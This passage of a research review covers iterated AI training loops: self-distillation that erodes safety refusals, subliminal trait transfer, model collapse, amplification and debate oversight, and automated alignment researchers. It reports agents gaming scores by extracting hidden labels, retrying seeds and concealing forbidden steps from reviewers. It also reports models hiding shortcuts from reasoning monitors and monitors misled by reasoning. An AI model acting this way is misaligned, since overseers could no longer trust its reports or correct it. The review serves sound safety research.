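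Larger models changed more. In the Qwen3 family, off-policy training with "Excellent" increased compliance by 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model became less compliant. This is partly because the small models complied more often to begin with and had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which makes the teacher's predictions differ more from the student's.

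### Harmless questions

Training on harmless questions can also make models unsafe. Random harmless questions did not have this effect in preliminary tests, so the researchers searched for ones that would. For each candidate, they estimated how one update on it would change the model's preference for harmful answers over refusals. They trained on the questions with the largest estimated increase and repeated the search every 20 updates as the model changed.

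Off-policy training produced these compliance rates on SORRY-Bench:

| Training questions and extra text | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests, "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless questions, "Excellent" | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless questions with the highest scores, "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |
| Harmless questions with the lowest scores, "Excellent" | 28% | 55% |

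The search needed examples of harmful answers, which came from a model that the earlier training had already made unsafe. The result shows that harmless questions can have this effect, but it cannot show how often a developer would choose such questions by accident.

The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. Questions with the lowest scores should be at least as safe as random ones. They were for Qwen3, but Phi-4's compliance more than doubled. The finding that random harmless questions do no damage may therefore hold only for some models, and developers cannot rely on these scores as a safety filter.

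### How a small shift could build up

Two control experiments suggest that the changing teacher caused the rise in compliance. Ordinary imitation of the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen as the original model did not increase it. Compliance rose only when every update to the student also updated the teacher.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that each round adds to the change. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model that opens with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with a title or a first step usually goes on to help. The difference between the trained models and the originals grew over training and was largest in the first few tokens.

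A changing teacher could matter so much because small shifts add up over successive rounds. Suppose the model begins with a refusal 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1 or log-odds of 4.6, and the cue lowers the log-odds by 0.1. A student that copies a frozen teacher perfectly will begin with a refusal 98.9% of the time, however long the training lasts. If the student becomes the next teacher, the cue lowers the log-odds by another 0.1 each round. After 50 rounds the log-odds are −0.4, and only 40% of answers begin with a refusal.

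The evidence does not support this calculation's assumption that the cue always pushes towards compliance. On the original models, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" left compliance unchanged or lowered it. The cues may have first changed the wording of refusals, and made harmful answers more likely only after the model had changed. Phi-4's answers might explain how this happened, since many of its safe answers already began helpfully. For example, when asked how to steal, it offered tips for protecting belongings. But Qwen3 became just as compliant, even though it usually began with a flat refusal.

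The explanation is therefore still a hypothesis about why the change accumulates, and it does little to explain why the change goes in a harmful direction. A more direct test would be to keep the first few tokens close to the original model's predictions and check whether compliance still rises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open which kinds of feedback cause the effect, and whether it appears when developers use self-distillation to improve a useful skill such as programming.

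### Traits that mostly fade or stay the same

A few months earlier, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They deliberately gave models a trait, trained new models on those models' outputs, and checked whether the trait grew over further cycles.

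The seven traits were a mystical, emotional tone called "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery of the user, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and a form of misalignment that showed up as reckless financial advice. The researchers created the seed model by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a small set of examples of one trait. The seed model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it. A separate language model scored each version's answers from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait. A run counted as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's at the fourth cycle or later.

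In the main supervised experiments, each new model started as a copy of the original, so only the training data passed from one cycle to the next. Traits usually faded or stayed about as strong as in the seed model. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing. When models wrote free-form documents instead of replies to users, a trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions often disappeared when the settings or random choices changed. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. They also repeated supervised runs that had shown growth, using new random choices. Growth returned in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seed model and in 1 of 170 that trained a new one. Hopelessness grew more reliably than the other traits,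 in 20 of 30 repeats from the same seed model under the standard procedure.

As a trait grew, the model's writing also tended to get much worse. One model with a nearly perfect score for superstitious optimism answered mostly in lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural check on amplification, because developers would notice a broken model. That check would not have worked in the self-distillation experiments, where models became unsafe but still did mathematics and followed instructions well.

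Preference training had a different result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each cycle continued from the latest model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment only a little. The writing usually stayed coherent, though sentences became shorter.

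This growth mostly vanished when each cycle restarted from the original model. Restarts similarly limited overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with retrained reward models. Among the DPO settings with restarts, a trait grew only in the one that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

It would be easy to conclude that continuing from the latest model is the danger. But Roe and colleagues also tried that without preference training, and it made little difference:

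| Type of training | Restart from the original model | Continue from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the latest model's outputs | Traits usually fade or hold steady | Similar pattern for hopelessness; no growth in a test with documents |
| Preference for the latest model's outputs over the original's | Traits mostly hold steady or fade | Bliss and superstitious optimism grow reliably |

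Reliable growth needed both continued training and a preference for recent outputs. Both could occur in a real service if its users liked flattery and the developer kept updating the same model on their ratings.

These experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait and at most about a thousand examples per cycle in the settings described here. The seed examples were also unusually extreme. The study began with traits strong enough to measure, so it is better evidence about whether repeated training strengthens an existing trait than about whether it can produce a new one.

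### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Deleting every example that shows a harmful trait does not reliably remove the trait from these loops, because a model can pick it up from another model's outputs even when none of them show it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains more than numbers and separators. A student trained on the remaining numbers, without the instruction, may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

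The original explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

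$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about, so learning to predict the teacher's numbers moves the student at least slightly towards the teacher as a whole, unless the change did not affect the numbers. This argument covers one small step from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same alignment later in training.

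Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model's weights. In their tests, the trait transferred best when this addition had an intermediate size, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, students trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% under an empty one. Without the training, the figure was 9%.

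Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when all the weights were trained, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it greatly increased transfer. When the teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any untreated control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median increase among them was less than one percentage point.

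A biased teacher can pass on a trait partly through how often it uses each number. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched the teacher's number frequencies but chose each number independently of the others. Across four traits and three Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In a larger model family, OLMo, they produced only 5% to 36%, so frequencies cannot be the whole explanation.

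A student model can also acquire a trait from text that it wrote itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, used teachers that gave harmful responses in one narrow setting. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers to harmless prompts and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. Misalignment passed to the student more strongly this way than when the student imitated text written by the teacher. The choice of prompts changed how much misalignment passed, and the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most.

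In recursive self-distillation, by contrast, no model had the harmful trait at the start. But once a trait has appeared, subliminal learning is one way it could persist despite filtering between rounds.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained each later model, always a fresh copy of the original, only on numbers generated by the model before it. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% by the tenth. After the first drop, it fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average, and the losses became smaller over time.

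When Vo and colleagues tested the tenth generation with an empty system prompt, none of the answers mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the tenth-generation models' shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even with the empty prompt.

The experiment followed three chains, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the decay rates may not be typical. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level. Vo and colleagues propose running the chain without restarts, under continued preference training, to see whether the trait grows.

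### Model collapse

Repeated training can also change a model without favouring any particular trait. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described how models trained on earlier models' outputs first lose rare material and later produce a narrow range of outputs. They named three sources of error: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model available.

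Finite samples are enough to cause collapse. If an answer has probability $q$ and the next model learns from $M$ samples, the chance that the answer is missing is

$$(1-q)^M.$$

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If it doesn't appear, a model that imitates the sample perfectly will never give that answer, and neither will later models trained on its outputs. If the process continues for long enough, only one answer remains. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a common answer is more likely to remain, but on average the process doesn't raise or lower any answer's probability.

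Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, predicted real text less well and produced some sequences that the original model would almost never have produced. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

Later research has narrowed the lesson many people drew from this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that adding a large enough share of real data can keep training stable. The prediction of collapse therefore applies to loops that replace their real data, which developers can choose to keep. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a notation error in the 2024 paper that did not affect its findings.

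Random loss of variety might explain some of the fragile results in the idempotence study. With only 30 or 40 examples per cycle, a few unusually strong ones could amplify a trait that would fade with a different sample. This is conjecture, and it does not explain hopelessness well, since that trait often grew again from the same seed model.

### Why some loops might drift

The self-distillation and idempotence studies seem to contradict each other, but their training procedures differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Let $d_j$ be the strength of a trait in round $j$, measured from the original model. Suppose that each round begins with a model of strength $s_j$, moves towards behaviour of strength $t_j$, and moves away from behaviour of strength $r_j$. A simple rule for the next round is

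$$d_{j+1} = s_j + k(t_j-r_j),$$

where $k$ measures how strongly one round of training acts. In imitation, the model moves away from its own starting behaviour, so $r_j = s_j$. In the DPO experiments, it moves away from the original model's answers, so $r_j = 0$. If an added cue changes the teacher's behaviour by $c$, the rule gives the following results:

| Training loop | Next value of the trait | Result over many rounds if $k$ is between 0 and 1 |
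|---|---|---|
| Imitation with restarts | $k\,d_j$ | Fades |
| Imitation without restarts | $d_j$ | Stays the same |
| DPO with restarts | $k\,d_j$ | Fades |
| DPO without restarts | $(1+k)\,d_j$ | Grows by a constant factor |
| Self-distillation with a frozen teacher | $d_j + k(c-d_j)$ | Settles at $c$ |
| Self-distillation with a changing teacher | $d_j + kc$ | Grows by a constant amount |

For example, if a trait begins at 10 points and $k$ is one half, three rounds of DPO reduce it to about 1 point with restarts and raise it to about 34 without them. Imitation copies an existing trait, usually imperfectly. Continued DPO adds to the trait because it keeps rewarding the difference between the latest model and the original. In self-distillation with a changing teacher, the cue creates a new difference in every round, so the student never reaches its target.

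This rule is a conjecture that fits the broad pattern of results, and neither study tested it. The studies also differed in their models, traits and tests. The idempotence study used LoRA for its imitation experiments, while the self-distillation study trained all the weights. In practice, $k$ and $c$ can also change during training. Hopelessness sometimes grew under imitation with restarts, which would require $k$ to exceed 1 for a while. In self-distillation, $c$ would have to turn towards compliance at some point, since the cues did not increase compliance in the original models.

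The rule suggests an experiment that could separate the effects of the teacher and the starting model. Researchers could repeat self-distillation with a changing teacher, but restart the student from the original model in every round. The trait's next value would be $k(d_j+c)$. If $k$ were 0.5, the trait would level off at $c$, no higher than with a frozen teacher. If $k$ were 0.9, it would level off at $9c$, and with perfect copying it would never level off. Restarts would therefore protect less as distillation became more accurate, because each new student would copy more of the teacher's accumulated change.

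Iterated amplification also has a changing teacher, which is how it improves. But a changing teacher could also let an unwanted side effect of the extra help accumulate along with the ability. Whether this happens depends partly on $H$, who can reject a bad answer before $X$ learns from it. The simulated users could not reject answers, and their praise continued after the refusals had stopped.

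## Outcomes or human reasoning as the source of correction

An overseer can reject a bad answer before $X$ learns from it, but only if the overseer recognises that the answer is bad. If $H$ and every copy of $X$ share a false belief, nothing inside the loop contradicts it, so the correction has to come from outside. Training can compare the system's predictions and plans with measured outcomes, as expert iteration does with the result of a game. It can also rely on human reasoning, as iterated amplification does, and treat an answer as good if people would reach it by a process they trust.

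### What outcomes can correct

Suppose $H$ believes that new rail lines attract 20% more passengers than they really do. Further rounds of amplification will not remove this error, but training a model on passenger counts would correct it, however confident $H$ was. Training on outcomes also lets a system exceed human skill, because it can reinforce a prediction that works even if nobody understands why.

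In their 2018 transit example, Christiano and colleagues considered two ordinary ways to train a model that compares designs. It could imitate human judgements, which may be far from the best possible, or learn to predict the long-term health of transit systems from data that take ten years to arrive. The delay limits the number of rounds more than the amount of data, since a developer could follow 100 cities at once. If forecasts for single cities typically miss by 40% in either direction, the average error over 100 cities is accurate to about 4 percentage points, so a 20% bias would be obvious. But each correction would take ten years, so four rounds of forecasting, building and retraining would take forty years. Training could start sooner with records of older systems, but these cover only designs that were built.

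A measure also has to reflect what people want. Passenger counts can show that a forecast was wrong, but not whether a cheaper ticket was worth two years of construction noise. If a city rewards a planning system for the number of boardings, the system could split direct routes in two so that each journey counts twice.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a good external measure would make their method unnecessary. An AI system could use the measure to search for whatever predictor worked best, and no human would need to propose a way of dividing up the problem. When no such measure exists, the way the problem is divided defines the task.

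### Decomposition by a human

Christiano and colleagues break the transit question into several levels of subquestions. Comparing the usefulness of two designs leads to questions about particular groups of passengers, likely delays and capacity at bottlenecks. Comparing costs leads to questions about the price of similar projects and how a city should trade immediate costs against distant ones. To answer the last question, $H$ can look up interest rates and the returns on other uses of the money, but must also decide how much the city should care about the distant future, which no measurement can settle.

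Decomposition therefore provides a training signal without waiting for outcomes, and the signal covers values as well as facts. But any mistakes $H$ makes about how the parts fit together carry over into training. Decomposition also works only on problems that people can break into parts. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on what Christiano's approach requires, asks whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if nobody in it knew the subject and each person had only 15 minutes with the book. Someone who had studied the subject for a year might find the same problem easy.

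Splitting a question in a sensible-looking way can also change the goal. The essay gives the example of dividing "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The answer will be an action optimised for an approximate description of the user's values. If the description is wrong, the action may be one the user would have stopped, and neither subquestion covers whether the user would object.

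### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

The same essay distinguishes two versions of $H$. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day per question, and may read as much of the input and the subanswers as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may only see messages from a small fixed set, so anything longer is divided among other copies of the overseer, who each look at a small piece.

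The restriction defends against manipulation. A message might corrupt the overseer who reads it, for example through a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, and that overseer could then pass it on. The danger grows with the size of the tree. If one message in 10,000 has this effect and each person reads one message, a tree of 156 people has a 1.5% chance of containing at least one corrupted person. After six rounds with five subquestions each, the tree has 3,906 people and the chance is 32%.

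Christiano has guessed that a set of $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ probably would not. The smaller set is large enough to include every two-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the larger set every message of about seven words. Developers could in principle test all $10^8$ messages. At ten seconds each, this would take about 140 years of ordinary working days, which a large team could manage. Testing $10^{30}$ messages would be impossible.

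If developers can record the overseer's response to every message, they can replace the overseer with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of that table could design a transit system should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

Low-bandwidth oversight discards tacit knowledge, which people can apply when they see a whole problem but cannot state as rules. A translator who sees two words at a time will translate worse than one who reads the full sentence. Christiano accepts this loss and suggests the system could learn to use outside help safely, including from human translators. Some tasks may also still be possible in a different form. Christiano played several rounds of a game in which two debaters made competing claims about an image that the judge could not see. A debater might say that the image showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then support the claim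 about the ears by saying that two lines met at an angle. If the disagreement came down to a single pixel, the judge could look at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, and that an amplified system could follow the same steps in reverse to classify the image.

Nobody recognises a cat this way, so the system would no longer be learning to reason as people do. People would first have to work out explicit procedures, even for difficult philosophical questions, and the system would learn those. The essay gives this as its reason for greater concern about Christiano's approach. Christiano considers low-bandwidth oversight the version most likely to remain secure as systems grow, but much of the method's appeal comes from imagining a sensible person who reads the whole question.

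### Feedback on the reasoning process

Overseers can also judge how a system reaches an answer. A transport engineer can check whether a ten-year forecast uses sound data and reasonable assumptions without waiting to see if it comes true. Rewarding a system on this basis reduces its incentive to pursue plans whose benefits nobody can explain. It also makes the system somewhat less capable, because an engineer may reject an unfamiliar method that would have worked.

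In an amplified team, the steps that $H$ reads determine the answer, because $H$ builds the answer from them. A language model's written reasoning is less closely tied to what the model does. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint were classed as faithful under other measures.

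Training directly on written reasoning can weaken the connection further. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a case from Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant.

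If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts would still have been visible, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking even though the total had grown.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. The reasoning then remains useful as evidence because training puts no direct pressure on it. An overseer can use it to find and repair a faulty training task without rewarding the model for writing cleaner explanations.

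Another approach is to train a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues did this first, then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded wrong answers when they followed a cue. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses were undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% without the earlier training, and the model mentioned the cue's influence 94% of the time. The earlier training made shortcuts easier to find but did not stop the model from taking them, so someone still had to act on what it admitted.

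Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Neither the number of cases nor the cause is public, and other tests have found that reasoning helps monitors. Apparently, a plausible explanation can sometimes make a reviewer less suspicious. This matters for a loop whose overseers get most of their explanations from the model.

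### Inaccessible information and the learned prior

A model may contain information that neither outcomes nor explanations reveal, which Christiano called "inaccessible information" in a 2020 essay. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may represent her thoughts in detail, but nobody can check its answers about what she is thinking. Training can reward an answer that sounds right, even if it differs from what the model represents.

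Developers could train the model on questions they can check and hope that it also answers the others truthfully. But the model could earn the same reward by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person in the overseer's position would believe, because the two answers agree on every question that the overseer can check correctly. They differ only where the overseer is mistaken or ignorant, which is where the model's knowledge would be most useful.

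In the transit example, a model could learn to predict residents' answers to a satisfaction survey, and it might also come to represent whether the new lines had improved their lives. Training it on more surveys would not give a planner that second fact. Christiano was concerned that a system pursuing a measurable goal could use all the information it had learned, while a system serving people's real aims could use only the information they managed to extract from it. Competition would then push developers towards measurable goals.

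Decomposition makes some of this information accessible, because $H$ can answer a hard question by building on answers that people can check. It helps less when the model's knowledge comes from patterns across millions of examples rather than from any argument a person could follow.

Christiano's proposal for that case, also from 2020, was to learn the human prior. A prior is what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. Ordinary training finds a network that fits past cases and then relies on the network's own way of extending the pattern to new ones. Christiano would instead search for a text $Z$, a long list of claims about the world, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

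$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

Here $P_H(Z)$ is how plausible people find the claims in advance, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$ is the probability people would assign to outcome $y_i$ in case $x_i$ if they accepted the claims. People then use the best $Z$ to predict outcomes in new cases, and a fast model learns to imitate those predictions.

This combines outcomes with human reasoning. Suppose planners compare two views, that passengers prefer rail to buses and that they care only about how often a service runs, and think the first is 1,000 times more plausible. If the figures from each city are twice as likely under the second view, ten cities are enough to outweigh the planners' initial opinion, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The outcomes correct the false belief, and people still judge how to apply the lesson to a kind of system that nobody has built.

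The drawback is that $Z$ has to contain, in a form people can use, everything that a network would otherwise learn from the data. Such a text might be far too long for anyone to read. People would need AI help to judge whether its claims were plausible and what they implied, so the method depends on amplification or debate working well. It would also miss knowledge that cannot be put into statements.

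### Obfuscated arguments

In AI debate, two systems argue about an answer before a human judge. Like iterated amplification, debate is recursive, because the debaters keep dividing the question until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, the author defends it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

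A dishonest debater can defeat this procedure by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit Beth Barnes, who described it in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate. Suppose an argument for a rail line depends on 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but has to choose one claim to attack, with a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The judge sees a long argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, as would be the case if the argument were sound. $H$ would face the same difficulty if a helper in iterated amplification supplied the 100 claims.

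An earlier solution made debaters write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. This lets an honest debater win efficiently, but gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task instead. One system, the prover, splits the question into claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

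In the rail example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%. The prover gains nothing on average by disputing any of them, because each one really is true 99% of the time as far as either system can tell. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

so the argument fails to establish its conclusion even though nobody has found the false claim.

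Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. The rail argument is unstable, since lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% cuts their combined probability to 37%. An argument that needs any 80 of the 100 claims would barely change. A prover with a correct but unstable argument loses because the judge cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but does not cause the judge to accept false conclusions. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

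Under the theorem, a dishonest system that knows more than its judge has less of an advantage. The theorem offers no way to correct the judge, because it takes human answers to the smallest questions as the standard of truth. It also assumes that the players have settled into their best strategies, and training may not bring real systems to that point. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate concern, that even honest debaters may reveal information they should have kept private.

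### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Two studies from Anthropic show what a loop can do when it has a measured outcome, and how its participants respond to the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

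$$\frac{s-w}{c-w},$$

where $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its accuracy after training with the teacher's supervision. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.25 would mean that the student reached 65%.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people preferred, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total across the agents) and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared results, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics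 and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse.

The gains did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, to train Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They tried only one method, and they suspect that a better way of drawing out the model's preferences would have helped. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

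The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others extracted the hidden labels by changing a single prediction, submitting both versions and comparing their scores. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

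The researchers had designed the tasks to resist gaming, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Some of the tricks also worked on the separate test data meant to expose them. Anthropic was able to detect the cheating and disqualify those entries because people still understood what the agents were doing. Wen and colleagues expect this to become harder if training rewards only results.

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used similar agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten faults in small language models, one at a time. For each fault, the agents worked with a wider set of measures, trying to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, and scored the method by the geometric mean of these shares. A method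 that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
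| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not revise it after seeing results. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. Anthropic also let the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, though only on these ten faults.

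This is strong evidence that measured outcomes can guide safety training, including training of a stronger model by a weaker one. The evidence covers faults that somebody has already defined and turned into a test. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues present as an objective alternative to fallible human judgement use a language model to grade the answers, so those scores are only as reliable as the grader.

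Chen and colleagues hid the test examples from the agents, had a monitor read all the code, and kept one benchmark completely separate. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. This can work because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods receive scores with a random error of 2 points, the best will look about 5 points better than it is. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or concealed a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

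Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and the newest Claude models in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a low rate matters in a loop that keeps only the highest-scoring attempts, because a successful cheat is more likely than an honest attempt to be among them.

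### Matching the source to the question

Outcomes suit questions where results arrive quickly, the measure is close to what people want, and someone can inspect how the system achieved its score. Human reasoning suits questions about values, and questions whose answers will arrive too late to guide training. Most large tasks contain both kinds, so a developer can choose the source of correction for each part:

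| Question about a transit design | When a measurement becomes available | Suitable source of correction |
|---|---|---|
| What did similar projects cost to build? | Already in the records | Outcomes |
| How often will trains run late? | Soon after opening | Outcomes, with checks for gaming |
| Will the system be in good health in the long run? | After about ten years | Decomposition, with outcomes as a later check |
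| How should the city weigh present costs against distant ones? | Never | Human reasoning |

The toy experiments of 2018 already had this structure, since $H$ could look up basic facts and had to combine them by a fixed procedure. In a real transit system, measuring costs and delays would stop errors about them from spreading up the tree, but it would not reveal mistakes in how $H$ combined the measurements. The city could check for such mistakes by comparing the whole forecast with what happened ten years later. This comparison would be most informative if developers had kept it out of training, because a system trained to pass a check can learn to pass it without fixing the fault.

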